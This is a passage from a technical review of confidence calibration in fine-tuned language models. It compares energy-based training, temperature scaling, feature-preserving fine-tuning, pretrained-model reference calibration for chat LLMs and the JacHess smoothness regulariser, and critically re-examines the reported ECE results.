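| QNLI | 0.929 | 0.923 | 0.043 | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| QQP | 0.904 | 0.900 | 0.034 | 0.034 | 0.033 | 0.032 |
| MRPC | 0.862 | 0.867 | 0.133 | 0.098 | 0.099 | 0.089 |
| CoLA | 0.539 | 0.545 | 0.182 | 0.150 | 0.131 | 0.133 |
| RTE | 0.724 | 0.797 | 0.279 | 0.207 | 0.148 | 0.182 |
| Average | | | 0.120 | 0.090 | 0.077 | 0.082 |

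The hidden variant lowers the average ECE by 36%. The cause is clearest on QNLI, where accuracy drops slightly, so the improvement must come from lower confidence. Assuming the model is overconfident in every bin, its mean confidence on QNLI fell from about 0.972 to 0.939. The method changes almost nothing on QQP, where the plain model was already the least overconfident.

On RTE, more than half of the 13-point improvement comes from higher accuracy, and the rest comes from a drop of roughly six points in confidence. PosCal, by comparison, left RoBERTa almost fully confident on this task.

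The RTE figures call for some caution because the test half has only about 138 examples, so the gain in accuracy amounts to ten more correct answers. According to the instructions published with their code, He and colleagues also tuned the method more heavily on the small tasks. For MRPC, CoLA, RTE and WNLI, they tried mask ratios of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 for each energy function, chose between K = 1 and K = 8, and reported the best result. That makes up to six settings per variant, while the plain model used the recommended settings for RoBERTa. They do not specify which half of the development set they used to choose the best result. If it was the test half, the small-task figures are too favourable.

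Some gain in accuracy is plausible, though. Ou (2022), in *Energy-Based Models with Applications to Speech and Language Processing*, reports that training an image classifier jointly with an energy-based model lowered its error rate from 25.7% to 15.1%. But in addition to 4,000 labelled images, that training used a much larger number of real unlabelled ones, whereas RoBERTa was trained only on the original texts and GPT-2's variations on them.

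### Does the energy explain the lower confidence?

He and colleagues suggest that a model which has learned what its inputs normally look like can be more cautious with unusual ones. To check this, they plotted each SST-2 test sentence's energy against the entropy of the prediction, which is higher when the model is less certain. With the hidden and sharp-hidden variants, predictions for high-energy sentences tended to be less certain.

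In one of the paper's examples from the sharp-hidden model, a review whose author felt "tired and drained" when the film ended has an energy of −9.37. The plain model gave the correct class a probability of 0.999, and the energy-trained model gave it 0.998. The sarcastic line about a film that stops time has a higher energy, −7.57. Energy training left the prediction for that line wrong but reduced confidence in it from 0.994 to 0.655. At K = 8, even an energy of −7.57 means a 99.6% chance that the text is real, so the model hardly treated the line as unusual.

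The formula for the hidden variant suggests how such a link could arise. To raise a filling's energy, the gradient lowers each logit in proportion to its softmax probability, so the larger logit falls faster and the gap between the logits narrows. Real texts get the opposite push, but it fades once the model classifies them as real. Real test sentences that resemble fillings could therefore end up with narrower gaps.

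The other evidence fits this explanation less well. He and colleagues did not see the link between energy and entropy on QNLI, where ECE fell by 63%. They did see it on SST-2, but most of the hidden variant's improvement there came from higher accuracy, and the implied mean confidence fell only from 0.992 to 0.988. The scalar variant is also hard to explain this way, because its energy comes from a separate layer and so the loss does not act on the logits directly. Its ECE still matches the hidden variant's on QNLI and is within 0.001 of it on SST-2.

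A simpler possibility is that the extra task acts as a general regulariser. All three variants train the same encoder to keep details of wording that distinguish real text from fillings, which may make it harder to memorise the labels. This is a guess, and no experiment in the paper tests which explanation is right. The test sentences also come from the same sources as the training data, so the results do not show whether the method makes a classifier less confident on text from other sources.

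### The comparison with temperature scaling

He and colleagues compared their method with temperature scaling and with the scaling-binning calibrator, which Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2019. Like Platt-Bin, scaling-binning fits a smooth curve and then gives every prediction in a bin the same value. The table shows the ECE:

| Task | Energy training, hidden | Temperature, fitted on training data | Temperature, fitted on held-out data | Scaling-binning, fitted on held-out data |
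|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SST-2 | 0.032 | 0.042 | 0.037 | 0.019 |
| QNLI | 0.016 | 0.030 | 0.018 | 0.021 |
| QQP | 0.033 | 0.034 | 0.026 | 0.021 |
| MRPC | 0.099 | 0.126 | 0.126 | 0.062 |
| CoLA | 0.131 | 0.175 | 0.109 | 0.048 |
| RTE | 0.148 | 0.275 | 0.235 | 0.042 |
| Average | 0.077 | 0.114 | 0.092 | 0.036 |

They regard the versions fitted on training data as the fair comparison, because energy training does not use the development set. But those versions are weak baselines, because a model's overconfidence barely shows on examples it has already learned. Anyone with a labelled dataset can set part of it aside. The held-out half of RTE's development set is less than 6% of the size of its training set, and QNLI's is less than 3%.

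With a temperature fitted on held-out data, the plain model is about as well calibrated as the energy-trained one on SST-2 and QNLI, and better calibrated on QQP and CoLA. He et al. call their method comparable to both held-out calibrators, but scaling-binning has less than half their method's average ECE on these six tasks. Part of that difference may come from how ECE is measured. Scaling-binning produces only a limited number of different probabilities, so the test examples fall into fewer bins, and chance differences between confidence and accuracy add less to the ECE.

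Temperature scaling does badly only on MRPC and RTE, which is odd because a single temperature should be able to bring average confidence down to average accuracy. On MRPC, the plain model's mean confidence is about 0.995 and its accuracy is 0.862. If every answer had the same logit gap, matching the two would take a temperature of about 2.9, but the reported ECE of 0.126 after scaling corresponds to a temperature of only about 1.2. On RTE, a model with an average confidence of 0.999 would need a temperature of about 7. QNLI, where temperature scaling worked well, needs only about 1.4.

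The small size of the held-out set probably accounts for little of the error. The accuracies of RTE's two halves would typically differ by about 0.05 by chance, far less than the remaining ECE of 0.235. Scaling-binning also reached an ECE of 0.042 with the same held-out examples. In an experiment on images, *Auditing Routing Entropy as an Uncertainty Signal in Attention-Residual Transformers* (2026) found that cutting the calibration set from 5,000 examples to 250 raised the ECE after temperature scaling only from 0.011 to 0.024.

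Incomplete optimisation fits the numbers better. MRPC's ECE is 0.126 whether the temperature is fitted on training data or held-out data, although the two should give very different temperatures. An optimiser that stopped close to its starting point would produce this match. It would also harm calibration most on the tasks that need the highest temperatures.

*Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) found that most of the temperature-scaling code it surveyed uses L-BFGS, a gradient-based optimiser, with step sizes that sometimes gave suboptimal results. A simple bisection search did at least as well and ran faster. Lightning UQ Box's current code (*Source code for lightning_uq_box.uq_methods.temp_scaling*) uses L-BFGS with a default step size of 0.01 and a limit of 50 iterations. If each step covered 1% of the remaining distance to the optimum, 50 steps would cover only about 40% of the starting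 distance.

Fitting the temperature is easy, and Guo and colleagues needed only ten iterations with a different optimiser. Desai and Durrett avoided incomplete optimisation by trying every temperature from 0.01 to 5 in steps of 0.01, although a limit of 5 might be too low for this RTE model. He and colleagues do not describe how they fitted the temperature, so we can only infer that incomplete optimisation caused the poor results on MRPC and RTE.

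### A plain model with much lower error on RTE

Guo, Pasunuru and Bansal (2021), in *An Overview of Uncertainty Calibration for Text Classification*, also fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on GLUE and tested it on half of each development set, calculating ECE with ten bins. On the large tasks, their plain models have a similar ECE to those of He and colleagues, at 5.5% on SST-2, 4.1% on QNLI and 4.2% on QQP. On the small tasks, their models are far less overconfident, with an ECE of 5.2% on MRPC, compared with 13.3% for He and colleagues, and 5.5% on RTE, compared with 27.9%.

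The number of bins cannot explain such a large difference. Going from 10 to 15 bins left the RTE figure at 5.5%, and even 50 bins raised it only to 11.2%. The model itself must have been different. Its accuracy on RTE was 64.7%, so its mean confidence was at most about 70%. It had probably not fitted the training set as closely, since the two studies used different training settings. The extreme overconfidence that energy training reduces on RTE therefore depends on the fine-tuning recipe. However, the model with the low ECE was also 15 points less accurate than the energy-trained model with the hidden variant.

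Guo, Pasunuru and Bansal also tested a more flexible form of temperature scaling, which replaces the single temperature with learned values. It lowered ECE to 1.7% on QQP, 1.9% on QNLI and 4.2% on MRPC, but raised it to 7.1% on RTE. Scaling-binning gave even lower ECE on SST-2, CoLA, MRPC, QQP and QNLI, but raised it to 7.3% on RTE and from 4.1% to 14.7% on WNLI. Recalibration can make calibration worse when the held-out set is this size and the plain model is already fairly well calibrated.

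### What the extra training costs

With K = 8, RoBERTa processes nine texts for every labelled example instead of one. The method also requires fine-tuning GPT-2 on the task and generating the fillings beforehand. For large datasets such as QQP, He and colleagues recommend generating four additional sets of fillings so that training does not reuse the same ones. The small tasks need less computation per run but more runs, because each mask ratio requires its own noise model.

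The extra computation alone does not explain the better calibration, since He and colleagues found that training the plain model for longer made its ECE worse. Once trained, the classifier runs as fast as a plain one because it no longer needs the fillings or GPT-2.

Whether the extra computation is worthwhile depends on the task. One pass over QQP at K = 8 uses about 2.9 million fillings, and the hidden variant lowered ECE there from 0.034 to 0.033, whereas a single temperature fitted on held-out labels lowered it to 0.026. RTE has fewer than 2,500 training pairs, so the method needs little computation there, and the reported calibration gain is the largest. He et al. did not apply temperature scaling to their energy-trained models, so it is unclear how much of that gain would remain if both the energy-trained model and the baseline had a well-fitted temperature.

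## Keeping the pretrained features during fine-tuning

Pretraining teaches RoBERTa to fill in masked words, which gives it a model of its inputs before fine-tuning starts. Energy training adds a second model of the inputs, while Guande He, Chen and Zhu (2023), in *Preserving Pre-trained Features Helps Calibrate Fine-tuned Language Models*, try to keep the original. (Tianxing He, who developed the energy method, is a different researcher.) They argue that the pretrained model's features, the vectors it computes for a text, support well-calibrated predictions, and that plain fine-tuning causes overconfidence by overwriting them. Researchers call this kind of loss catastrophic forgetting.

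### Confidence before and after fine-tuning

To measure calibration before fine-tuning, Guande He and colleagues masked part of each text and had RoBERTa-base predict the missing tokens from its whole vocabulary. The table shows the ECE in percent:

| Text | 15% masked | 30% masked | 50% masked |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| WikiText-103 (Wikipedia articles) | 3.89 | 3.73 | 4.30 |
| MNLI | 2.68 | 3.61 | 5.65 |
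| QQP | 4.23 | 4.74 | 6.19 |
| TwitterPPDB | 7.52 | 8.45 | 10.12 |

RoBERTa's error is low on Wikipedia, as expected, because its pretraining data included Wikipedia. The error is almost as low on Quora questions and even lower on MNLI at the usual masking rate. It grows only moderately when half the tokens are masked, although pretraining masked just 15%. The error is highest on tweets.

They then fine-tuned the model on QQP for three passes and tracked its average confidence on held-out Quora pairs, pairs of tweets and Wikipedia text. Confidence rose on all three and was highest throughout on the Wikipedia text, where it approached 100% by the end, even though that text has nothing to do with duplicate questions. They add that early stopping and temperature scaling cannot fix this. Even after scaling, the model's predictions on the Wikipedia passages would rank among its most confident.

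High confidence on Wikipedia text may be justified, though. An encyclopedia passage is not a pair of duplicate questions, so a confident "not duplicate" would be reasonable, and average confidence does not show which class the model chose. The tweets are better evidence because they have labels. The plain model classified 86.15% of them correctly with an ECE of 10.09%, which implies a mean confidence of about 96% if it was overconfident in every bin.

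### Methods that stay close to the pretrained model

If models become overconfident because they lose pretrained features during fine-tuning, any method that preserves those features should reduce the overconfidence. Guande He and colleagues tested several such methods that other researchers had developed for different purposes, and one of their own.

Adapters, LoRA and prefix tuning freeze the pretrained weights and train a small number of new ones. In prefix tuning, the new weights are vectors prepended to the attention keys and values.

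Weight decay towards the pretrained weights trains the whole network but adds a penalty to the loss:

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w - w_0\|^2$$

Here $w$ stands for the current weights and $w_0$ for the pretrained ones. Ordinary weight decay pulls the weights towards zero, which can move them away from their pretrained values.

Mixout, which Lee, Cho and Kang (2019), in *Mixout*, introduced, has a similar effect by a random route. At each training step, it picks neurons with probability $p$ and temporarily resets their outgoing weights to the pretrained values. For the other neurons, it replaces each weight $w$ with

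$$w_0 + \frac{w - w_0}{1-p}.$$

With $p = 0.9$, the setting in the calibration experiments, a weight spends 90% of the steps at its pretrained value and 10% at ten times its actual distance from it. The average is still $w$, but every departure from the pretrained weights now adds noise to the network, so training favours small departures. Lee and colleagues prove that the average loss under Mixout is at least

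$$L(w) + \frac{mp}{2(1-p)}\|w-w_0\|^2,$$

where $L(w)$ is the ordinary loss and $m$ measures how strongly it curves. The proof requires a strongly convex loss, which neural networks don't have, so it motivates the method rather than guaranteeing its effect.

Mixout is meant to make fine-tuning more stable on small datasets, where BERT-large sometimes fails, doing no better than chance. Over 20 runs on CoLA, Mixout with $p = 0.7$ reduced the number of failures from seven to one. On RTE, $p = 0.9$ raised average accuracy from 56.5% to 64.3%. On the much larger SST-2, Mixout made almost no difference. These experiments did not measure calibration.

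The new method from Guande He and colleagues keeps the masked-word task going during fine-tuning:

$$\text{loss} = \text{cross-entropy} + \alpha\sum_{i \in M} D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(p_i^{\text{pre}} \,\|\, p_i\bigr) + \beta\|f(x)\|$$

The cross-entropy uses the labelled examples as before. The middle term covers the set $M$ of masked positions in unlabelled text. At each one it compares the original model's probabilities over the vocabulary, $p_i^{\text{pre}}$, with those of the model in training, $p_i$. If the original model gave two words similar probabilities, the new one should too. This is distillation, which trains one model to reproduce another's probabilities. A simpler version uses the true missing word as the target instead of the original model's probabilities.

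The last term penalises the length of the vector $f(x)$ that the encoder computes for a labelled text. Shorter vectors give smaller logits, so the term directly limits logit growth. The paper likens its effect to temperature scaling.

The unlabelled text can come from the task's own training set or from Wikipedia. On QQP, joint training takes about twice as long as plain fine-tuning, Mixout takes about 2.4 times as long, and weight decay towards the pretrained weights adds almost no time.

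### Results on Quora pairs and tweets

All the models below are RoBERTa-base, trained on the Quora pairs that Desai and Durrett used. The figures are percentages, measured without temperature scaling. The figures for guided mixup and Bayesian attention, which treats attention weights as random variables, come from earlier papers.

| Method | Accuracy, QQP | ECE, QQP | Accuracy, TwitterPPDB | ECE, TwitterPPDB |
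|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain | 91.26 | 2.44 | 86.15 | 10.09 |
| Bayesian attention | 91.72 | 1.74 | 87.31 | 9.42 |
| Guided mixup | 89.75 | 2.18 | 87.63 | 3.96 |
| Adapters | 90.18 | 1.37 | 85.63 | 9.84 |
| LoRA | 88.54 | 1.05 | 85.51 | 8.55 |
| Prefix tuning | 87.67 | 1.46 | 85.26 | 8.02 |
| Decay towards pretrained weights | 89.95 | 1.25 | 85.28 | 8.01 |
| Mixout | 89.77 | 1.17 | 83.69 | 5.75 |
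| Joint, task text | 90.42 | 0.57 | 86.67 | 6.49 |
| Joint, task text, distillation | 90.86 | 0.50 | 86.26 | 6.06 |
| Joint, Wikipedia | 89.75 | 0.78 | 86.77 | 2.86 |
| Joint, Wikipedia, distillation | 90.50 | 0.91 | 86.50 | 1.27 |
| The same with label smoothing | 90.42 | 0.77 | 86.38 | 2.21 |

Every method that protects the pretrained features lowers ECE on both test sets but loses between 0.4 and 3.6 points of accuracy on QQP. Temperature scaling is a stronger baseline than plain fine-tuning. With a temperature fitted on Quora pairs, Desai and Durrett's plain RoBERTa had an ECE of 0.88% on QQP and 7.86% on tweets, with no loss of accuracy. Adapters, LoRA, prefix tuning and the weight-decay penalty all have higher ECE than that on both test sets, and Mixout has lower ECE only on tweets.

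Only joint training on Wikipedia text with distillation nearly removes the calibration error on tweets. Accuracy hardly changes, so the improvement comes from lower confidence. If the model is still overconfident in every bin, its confidence falls from about 96% to about 88%. The choice of text matters most. With distillation, switching from the task's own text to Wikipedia lowers the error from 6.06% to 1.27%. Distillation makes a clear difference only with Wikipedia text.

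The joint method had an advantage in this comparison because Guande He and colleagues chose its settings using validation data from both Quora and Twitter, but chose the learning rates for adapters, LoRA and prefix tuning by accuracy on Quora alone. A temperature fitted to the same labelled tweets would also have been a much stronger baseline than one fitted to Quora pairs.

Label smoothing contributes almost nothing to these results. The smoothing rate on QQP was only 0.01, which should lower a confidence of 0.90 by less than one percentage point. Adding smoothing lowered the ECE on QQP from 0.91% to 0.77%, well within the variation between runs, but raised the ECE on tweets from 1.27% to 2.21%. Smoothing also raised the error on both natural language inference sets.

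The exception is choosing a sentence's continuation, where the error with smoothing fell from 1.94% to 1.20% in-domain and from 5.23% to 1.62% on HellaSWAG. But the smoothed model also had a different masking rate, a stronger penalty on vector length and a learning rate five times as high, so we cannot attribute the whole drop to smoothing.

Freezing the pretrained weights does not reliably improve calibration. The clearest failures are on the continuation task, where plain fine-tuning had an in-domain ECE of 1.38%, compared with 3.25% for adapters, 4.20% for prefix tuning and 5.12% for LoRA.

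### Whether lost features are the cause

The main weakness of the explanation is the new classification head. After training on a huge amount of text, the encoder and its language-modelling head are together well calibrated on masked words. Fine-tuning replaces that head with one whose weights are initially random. The pretrained model has no calibrated probability for a label such as "duplicate" to preserve, and the new head can produce oversized logits even from good features.

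The masked-word figures also do not show that calibration got worse on familiar text. Plain fine-tuned RoBERTa has an ECE of 2.44% on QQP, lower than the pretrained model's 4.23% on masked words from the same source. The two tasks are too different to compare directly, but there is little sign here that fine-tuning destroyed the model's calibration. On tweets, the jointly trained classifier's ECE is 1.27%, far below the pretrained model's 7.52% on masked words, so the classifier cannot simply have inherited its good calibration from the pretrained model.

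Guande He and colleagues have evidence linking preserved features to better calibration. As they raised the weight α of the masked-word term, the features stayed closer to the pretrained ones and ECE fell, until the term became strong enough to damage accuracy. But a stronger masked-word term also interferes with memorising the labels, which would limit logit growth whatever happened to the features. The same problem applies to LoRA, whose accuracy on QQP is almost three points below that of plain fine-tuning, so it probably fitted the training pairs less closely.

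One of their own observations counts against the explanation. After joint training on the task's own text, Wikipedia passages were still easy to tell apart from other texts in the feature space, yet the classifier was more confident on them than the version trained with Wikipedia text. It was also more confident on passages from BookCorpus, a collection of books that neither version had seen during fine-tuning. So a model can keep the features that distinguish unfamiliar text without its classification head using them.

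Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, provide something close to a direct test. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on RTE, either in the usual way or after first training the head alone on frozen features. Training the head first means that the features change less afterwards. Its weights also become much larger:

| Method | Size of head weights | ECE (%) | ECE after temperature scaling (%) |
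|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Full fine-tuning | 0.78 | 21.16 | 5.13 |
| Head first, then full fine-tuning | 31.0 | 21.72 | 5.48 |
| LoRA | 1.21 | 11.92 | 6.17 |
| Head first, then LoRA | 31.0 | 18.14 | 5.72 |

With LoRA, training the head first cut the distance the features moved from 10.6 to 4.6, but ECE rose by six points. With full fine-tuning, training the head first barely changed ECE. So preserving the features is not enough to prevent overconfidence. The experiment does not rule out that preserving them helps, because the larger head both preserves the features and raises confidence.

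In the first row, full fine-tuning left the head almost as small as it was at the start (0.78 in both cases), yet the model still became badly overconfident. The growth in the logits must therefore have come from changes in the encoder's vectors. The joint loss acts on these changes by penalising vector length, which a penalty on the head's weights alone would not do.

Temperature scaling brought all four models to an ECE of 5 or 6% on RTE. It divides the logits by a single number, which cannot restore a lost feature, so most of the in-domain calibration error came from the scale of the logits. This also supports the suspicion that Tianxing He and colleagues fitted their temperatures badly, since their plain RoBERTa still had an ECE of 23.5% on RTE after scaling.

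*Fine-Tuning is Fine, if Calibrated* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion about a different kind of forgetting. When a classifier trained on many classes is fine-tuned on only a few of them, its accuracy on the others drops sharply. The features for those other classes remained intact and were often better than before. Accuracy fell because the logits for the two groups of classes were no longer on the same scale.

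Some later evidence gives more support to the lost-features account. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) tests a fine-tuning method that limits forgetting in language models. Each model states its confidence in its answers as a number from 0 to 100. In one comparison, standard fine-tuning raised the Brier score by 14.7 points and the new method by 9.1. Less forgetting went with a smaller increase, although most of the increase remained. These results also concern stated confidence, which is a different quantity from a classifier's softmax probability.

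The explanation is most useful for unfamiliar text. If a classifier maps tweets, Quora questions and Wikipedia articles to similar vectors, it can't adjust its confidence to the kind of text, and changing the temperature doesn't fix this. There was little to explain in-domain, where plain RoBERTa's confidence on QQP was off by only about 2.4 points. The experiments leave out small tasks such as RTE and MRPC.

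### The pretrained model's confidence as a reference

Large language models allow a more direct approach, because a pretrained one can already answer multiple-choice questions by giving each option letter a probability. These probabilities are often better calibrated than those of the chat model built from it. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the pretrained model's probabilities to set the chat model's temperature without labels.

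One way to set the chat model's temperature without labels is to give both models the same questions and choose the temperature that brings the chat model's probabilities closest to the pretrained model's. This makes the chat model underconfident, because the two models sometimes choose different answers. Suppose a question has two options and the pretrained model gives a probability of 0.40 to the one the chat model ranks higher. No temperature can take the chat model's confidence below 0.50, so the best match is an infinite temperature. With two classes, every disagreement pushes the fitted temperature up. The chat model is also usually more accurate, so the probabilities the pretrained model gives to the chat model's answers are often too low.

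Beier Luo and colleagues therefore fit the temperature only on questions where the models agree. On MMLU, this lowered the ECE of Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 chat model from 23.7% to 8.6%. Ordinary temperature scaling reached 9.7%, but it was fitted on only a small labelled set for each of the 57 subjects. The reference can also be a different model. With the pretrained Gemma 3 as the reference, the ECE of OpenAI's GPT-4o on medical exam questions fell from 21.2% to 7.0%.

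Discarding every disagreement wastes a lot of data. In *SupportCal*, Linhan Luo, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that the typical pair of models disagreed on 29% of the medical questions and 47% of a set of mathematics problems. They keep these questions but weight each one, giving it more weight if the pretrained model gave the chat model's answer nearly as much probability as its own and if other pretrained models also supported that answer. Averaged over 12 chat models, ECE on the medical questions was 6.65% with the agreement-only method and about 5.1% with weighting.

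*BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to free-form answers. The chat model writes an answer, and the confidence is the average probability that the pretrained model assigns to the answer's tokens. For an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 chat model, this lowered ECE on trivia questions from 17.3% to 3.1%. On Natural Questions, a harder set, ECE was still 24.6%.

Tan and colleagues also tested a version that takes less compute. They trained a single linear map from the chat model's final vectors to the pretrained model's, then computed the confidence from the mapped vectors. On the trivia questions this gave an ECE of 3.9%, almost as good as running the pretrained model itself. A linear map could not have recovered the information behind the pretrained model's confidence if post-training had erased it.

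The pretrained model is not always a good reference. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested Qwen3 models, which write out their reasoning before answering. On every model and dataset, the pretrained model's confidence did poorly compared with self-consistency, which samples several answers and measures how often they agree.

None of this applies directly to a GLUE classifier, because pretrained BERT has no classification head and so gives no probability to a label such as "duplicate". With OPT or Llama 2, one could ask the question in a prompt. Xie and colleagues avoid the problem because their reference model, a copy saved early in fine-tuning, already has a trained head. They also average the early model's feature vectors over the training examples in each class, giving more weight to examples it classified confidently. An example's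 similarity to these averages gives a second set of target probabilities, so an example between two classes keeps a less certain target for the rest of training.

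## How JacHess smooths a model's internal representations

JacHess, a method by Jukić and Šnajder, discourages a model's features from changing sharply when the input changes only a little. It lets the features move away from their pretrained values, unlike most of the methods in the last section. It is named after the Jacobian and the Hessian, two kinds of matrices of derivatives. Jukić and Šnajder published it as a preprint in 2024 and, after revision, in a journal in 2025. *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis*, Jukić's 2025 doctoral thesis, gives the fullest account of why smoother features should improve calibration.

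### Slopes, curvature and their norms

Suppose part of a network turns an input vector $x$ of $n$ numbers into an output $f(x)$ of $m$ numbers. The Jacobian at $x$ is the $m \times n$ matrix of first derivatives, $J_{ij} = \partial f_i/\partial x_j$. A small change $\delta$ in the input changes the output by about $J\delta$. For example, with

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

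a step of 0.1 in the first input moves the output by 0.3, and the same step in the second input moves it by 0.1.

The spectral norm $\|J\|_2$ is the largest factor by which the matrix stretches any step, here 3. The Frobenius norm $\|J\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, here $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.16. The Frobenius norm is much easier to estimate, and because it is never smaller than the spectral norm, reducing it also limits the spectral norm.

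A function is Lipschitz continuous with constant $L$ if

$$\|f(x) - f(x')\| \le L\,\|x - x'\|$$

for every pair of inputs. The constant works as a speed limit, and the spectral norm of the Jacobian cannot exceed it anywhere. Finding the smallest valid $L$ for a neural network is NP-hard, so Jukić and Šnajder penalise the Jacobian at individual texts instead. That lowers the slope near those texts but guarantees nothing elsewhere. *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (2018) describes what can go wrong. When a gradient penalty far outweighed the cross-entropy on a simple two-dimensional problem, training drifted towards solutions with zero gradient only in certain areas, usually near the edges of the data. A penalty on curvature behaved more sensibly.

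The Hessian measures curvature, which is how the slope itself changes. Each output number $f_i$ has its own Hessian, the $n \times n$ matrix of second derivatives $\partial^2 f_i/\partial x_j\partial x_k$. If the Hessian is small, a low slope at one text stays low over a wider neighbourhood, so the Hessian penalty complements the Jacobian penalty.

### Two earlier penalties on the logits

Both of the methods that JacHess builds on come from image classification, and both penalise only the logits. Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, add the squared Frobenius norm of the logits' Jacobian to the loss:

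$$\text{loss} = \text{cross-entropy} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|J(x)\|_F^2$$

On images of handwritten digits, the Jacobian penalty lowered the Jacobian's norm from 32.9 to 1.1 and left test accuracy at about 99%. The penalty was meant to make the network withstand noise and deliberate tampering, but it is also relevant to calibration. In a linear classifier, the Jacobian is the weight matrix, so the penalty is an ordinary L2 penalty. Tripling all the logits multiplies the penalty by nine, so it directly discourages the logit growth that causes overconfidence.

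Mustafa, Vandermeulen and Kloft (2020), in *Input Hessian Regularization of Neural Networks*, add a term for curvature. For two classes, let $g(x)$ be the logit gap in favour of the predicted class. They prove that any change to the input that flips the answer must have a length of at least

$$\max_{R>0}\,\min\left\{R,\ \frac{g(x)}{\|\nabla g(x)\| + \frac{R}{2}K_R}\right\},$$

where $K_R$ is the largest spectral norm of the Hessian of $g$ within distance $R$ of $x$. With a gap of 6, a gradient of length 2 and no curvature, the answer is safe against any change shorter than 3. If $K_R$ is 2, the safe distance drops to 1.65.

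Their method, Cross-Hölder regularisation, penalises both terms in the denominator but not the numerator, the logit gap, because cross-entropy already increases it. A wide gap helps robustness but causes poor calibration. On two datasets of small images, adding the curvature term made networks more resistant to strong attacks than a gradient penalty alone did.

Jukić and Šnajder compare JacHess with both methods. They describe Cross-Hölder regularisation as penalising the Hessian's Frobenius norm, but Mustafa and colleagues penalise its operator norm (the spectral norm, if lengths are Euclidean), which they find with a ten-step search at each update. The baseline in the JacHess experiments may therefore differ somewhat from the original method.

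### Embeddings in place of tokens

JacHess takes derivatives with respect to a language model's token embeddings rather than the tokens themselves. A token cannot change by a small amount, as a pixel's brightness can. Its number in the vocabulary is only an index, so the network's output has no derivative with respect to it. But the model's first step is to replace each token with an embedding, a vector of 4,096 numbers in Llama 2, and everything the network does after that is differentiable.

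Nearly all the points around a word's embedding do not correspond to any word. A low slope at "good" limits the effect of changing it to "great" only if the slope stays low between the two embeddings. Jukić and Šnajder therefore also tested the models on texts with some of the words replaced by an "unknown" token, and JacHess helped on those texts.

### Estimating a norm without building the matrix

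In Llama 2, the Jacobian that relates one token's embedding to one token's output vector has 16.8 million entries. Backpropagation finds one row at a time, so computing the norm exactly would take 4,096 backward passes. Random projection needs only one. Draw a vector $v$ of $m$ independent standard normal numbers and form the dot product of $v$ and $f(x)$. This is a single number, and a backward pass gives its gradient, $v^\top J$. The average squared length of that gradient is

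$$\mathbb{E}\,\|v^\top J\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\left[v^\top JJ^\top v\right] = \sum_{a,b}(JJ^\top)_{ab}\,\mathbb{E}[v_a v_b] = \text{Tr}(JJ^\top) = \|J\|_F^2.$$

The sum reduces to the trace because $\mathbb{E}[v_a v_b]$ is 1 when $a = b$ and 0 otherwise. This is Hutchinson's estimator, which dates from 1989.

For the 2 × 2 matrix above, $v^\top J$ is $(3v_1, v_2)$ and its squared length is $9v_1^2 + v_2^2$. Since $v_1^2$ and $v_2^2$ each average 1, the estimate averages 9 + 1 = 10, the correct squared norm.

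The result changes if we first scale $v$ to length 1. The vector (1, 0) then gives 9 and (0, 1) gives 1, and the average over all directions is 5. The squared entries of a unit vector average $1/m$ instead of 1, so we have to multiply the estimate by the output dimension, here 2. Hoffman and colleagues use unit vectors and include this factor in their algorithm, although one of their formulas omits it. The preprint by Jukić and Šnajder uses unit vectors without the factor, which would make the norm 64 times too small for a Llama 2 layer. The published version fixes this by drawing $v$ from the standard normal distribution without rescaling it. Both versions report the same GLUE scores, so the error was probably in the description and not in the experiments.

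A single draw is noisy, with a standard deviation of 12.8 around the average of 10 in the example. The errors largely cancel over a batch, and Hoffman and colleagues found that one projection with batches of 100 images worked almost as well as the exact norm. JacHess also takes the square root of the estimate, which biases it downwards. With one draw, the example gives 2.67 on average instead of 3.16. The bias shrinks with more draws and is small in a large layer where many directions contribute to the norm.

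The same method works for the Hessian $H$ of one output number. The first backward pass gives the number's gradient. Taking the dot product of this gradient with a random vector $v$, this time with $n$ entries, and differentiating again gives $Hv$, whose average squared length is $\|H\|_F^2$.

For a two-class task, the Jacobian of the logits has only two rows, so the earlier methods could compute it exactly with two backward passes. JacHess needs the estimator because it applies its penalty to the network's internal representations, which are much longer vectors.

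### The penalty over all layers

JacHess treats each transformer block as a layer and adds up the norms over all $K$ of them:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(\lambda_1^{(k)}\|J^{(k)}\|_F + \lambda_2^{(k)}\sum_{d\in D^{(k)}}\|H_d^{(k)}\|_F\right)$$

$J^{(k)}$ is the Jacobian of block $k$'s output with respect to the embeddings, $H_d^{(k)}$ is the Hessian of the $d$-th number in that output, and $D^{(k)}$ is a random sample of those numbers. The weights $\lambda_1^{(k)}$ and $\lambda_2^{(k)}$ set the strength of the penalty on each block. The method also sums the norms over all tokens in a text, so, as described, a long text adds more to the penalty than a short one.

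| Method | Outputs penalised | Slope term | Curvature term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian regularisation | Logits | Squared Frobenius norm | None |
| Cross-Hölder regularisation | Differences between logits | Length of the gradient | Operator norm |
| JacHess | Every transformer block | Frobenius norm | Frobenius norm, for a sample of dimensions |

Sampling makes the curvature term practical to compute. Llama 2 has 32 blocks with 4,096 output dimensions each, which makes 131,072 Hessians for every token. Jukić and Šnajder sample ten dimensions per block, leaving 320 Hessians, and draw a new sample for each batch so that the penalty covers different dimensions over time. The formula adds up the sampled norms without averaging them, so sampling 50 dimensions per block instead of ten would make the curvature term about five times as large, as well as more representative.

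JacHess takes every derivative with respect to the embeddings, so the Jacobian of a late block depends on all the blocks before it. Even if the $K$ terms were weighted equally, the penalty would not treat the blocks equally, because the first block affects all $K$ terms and the last affects only one.

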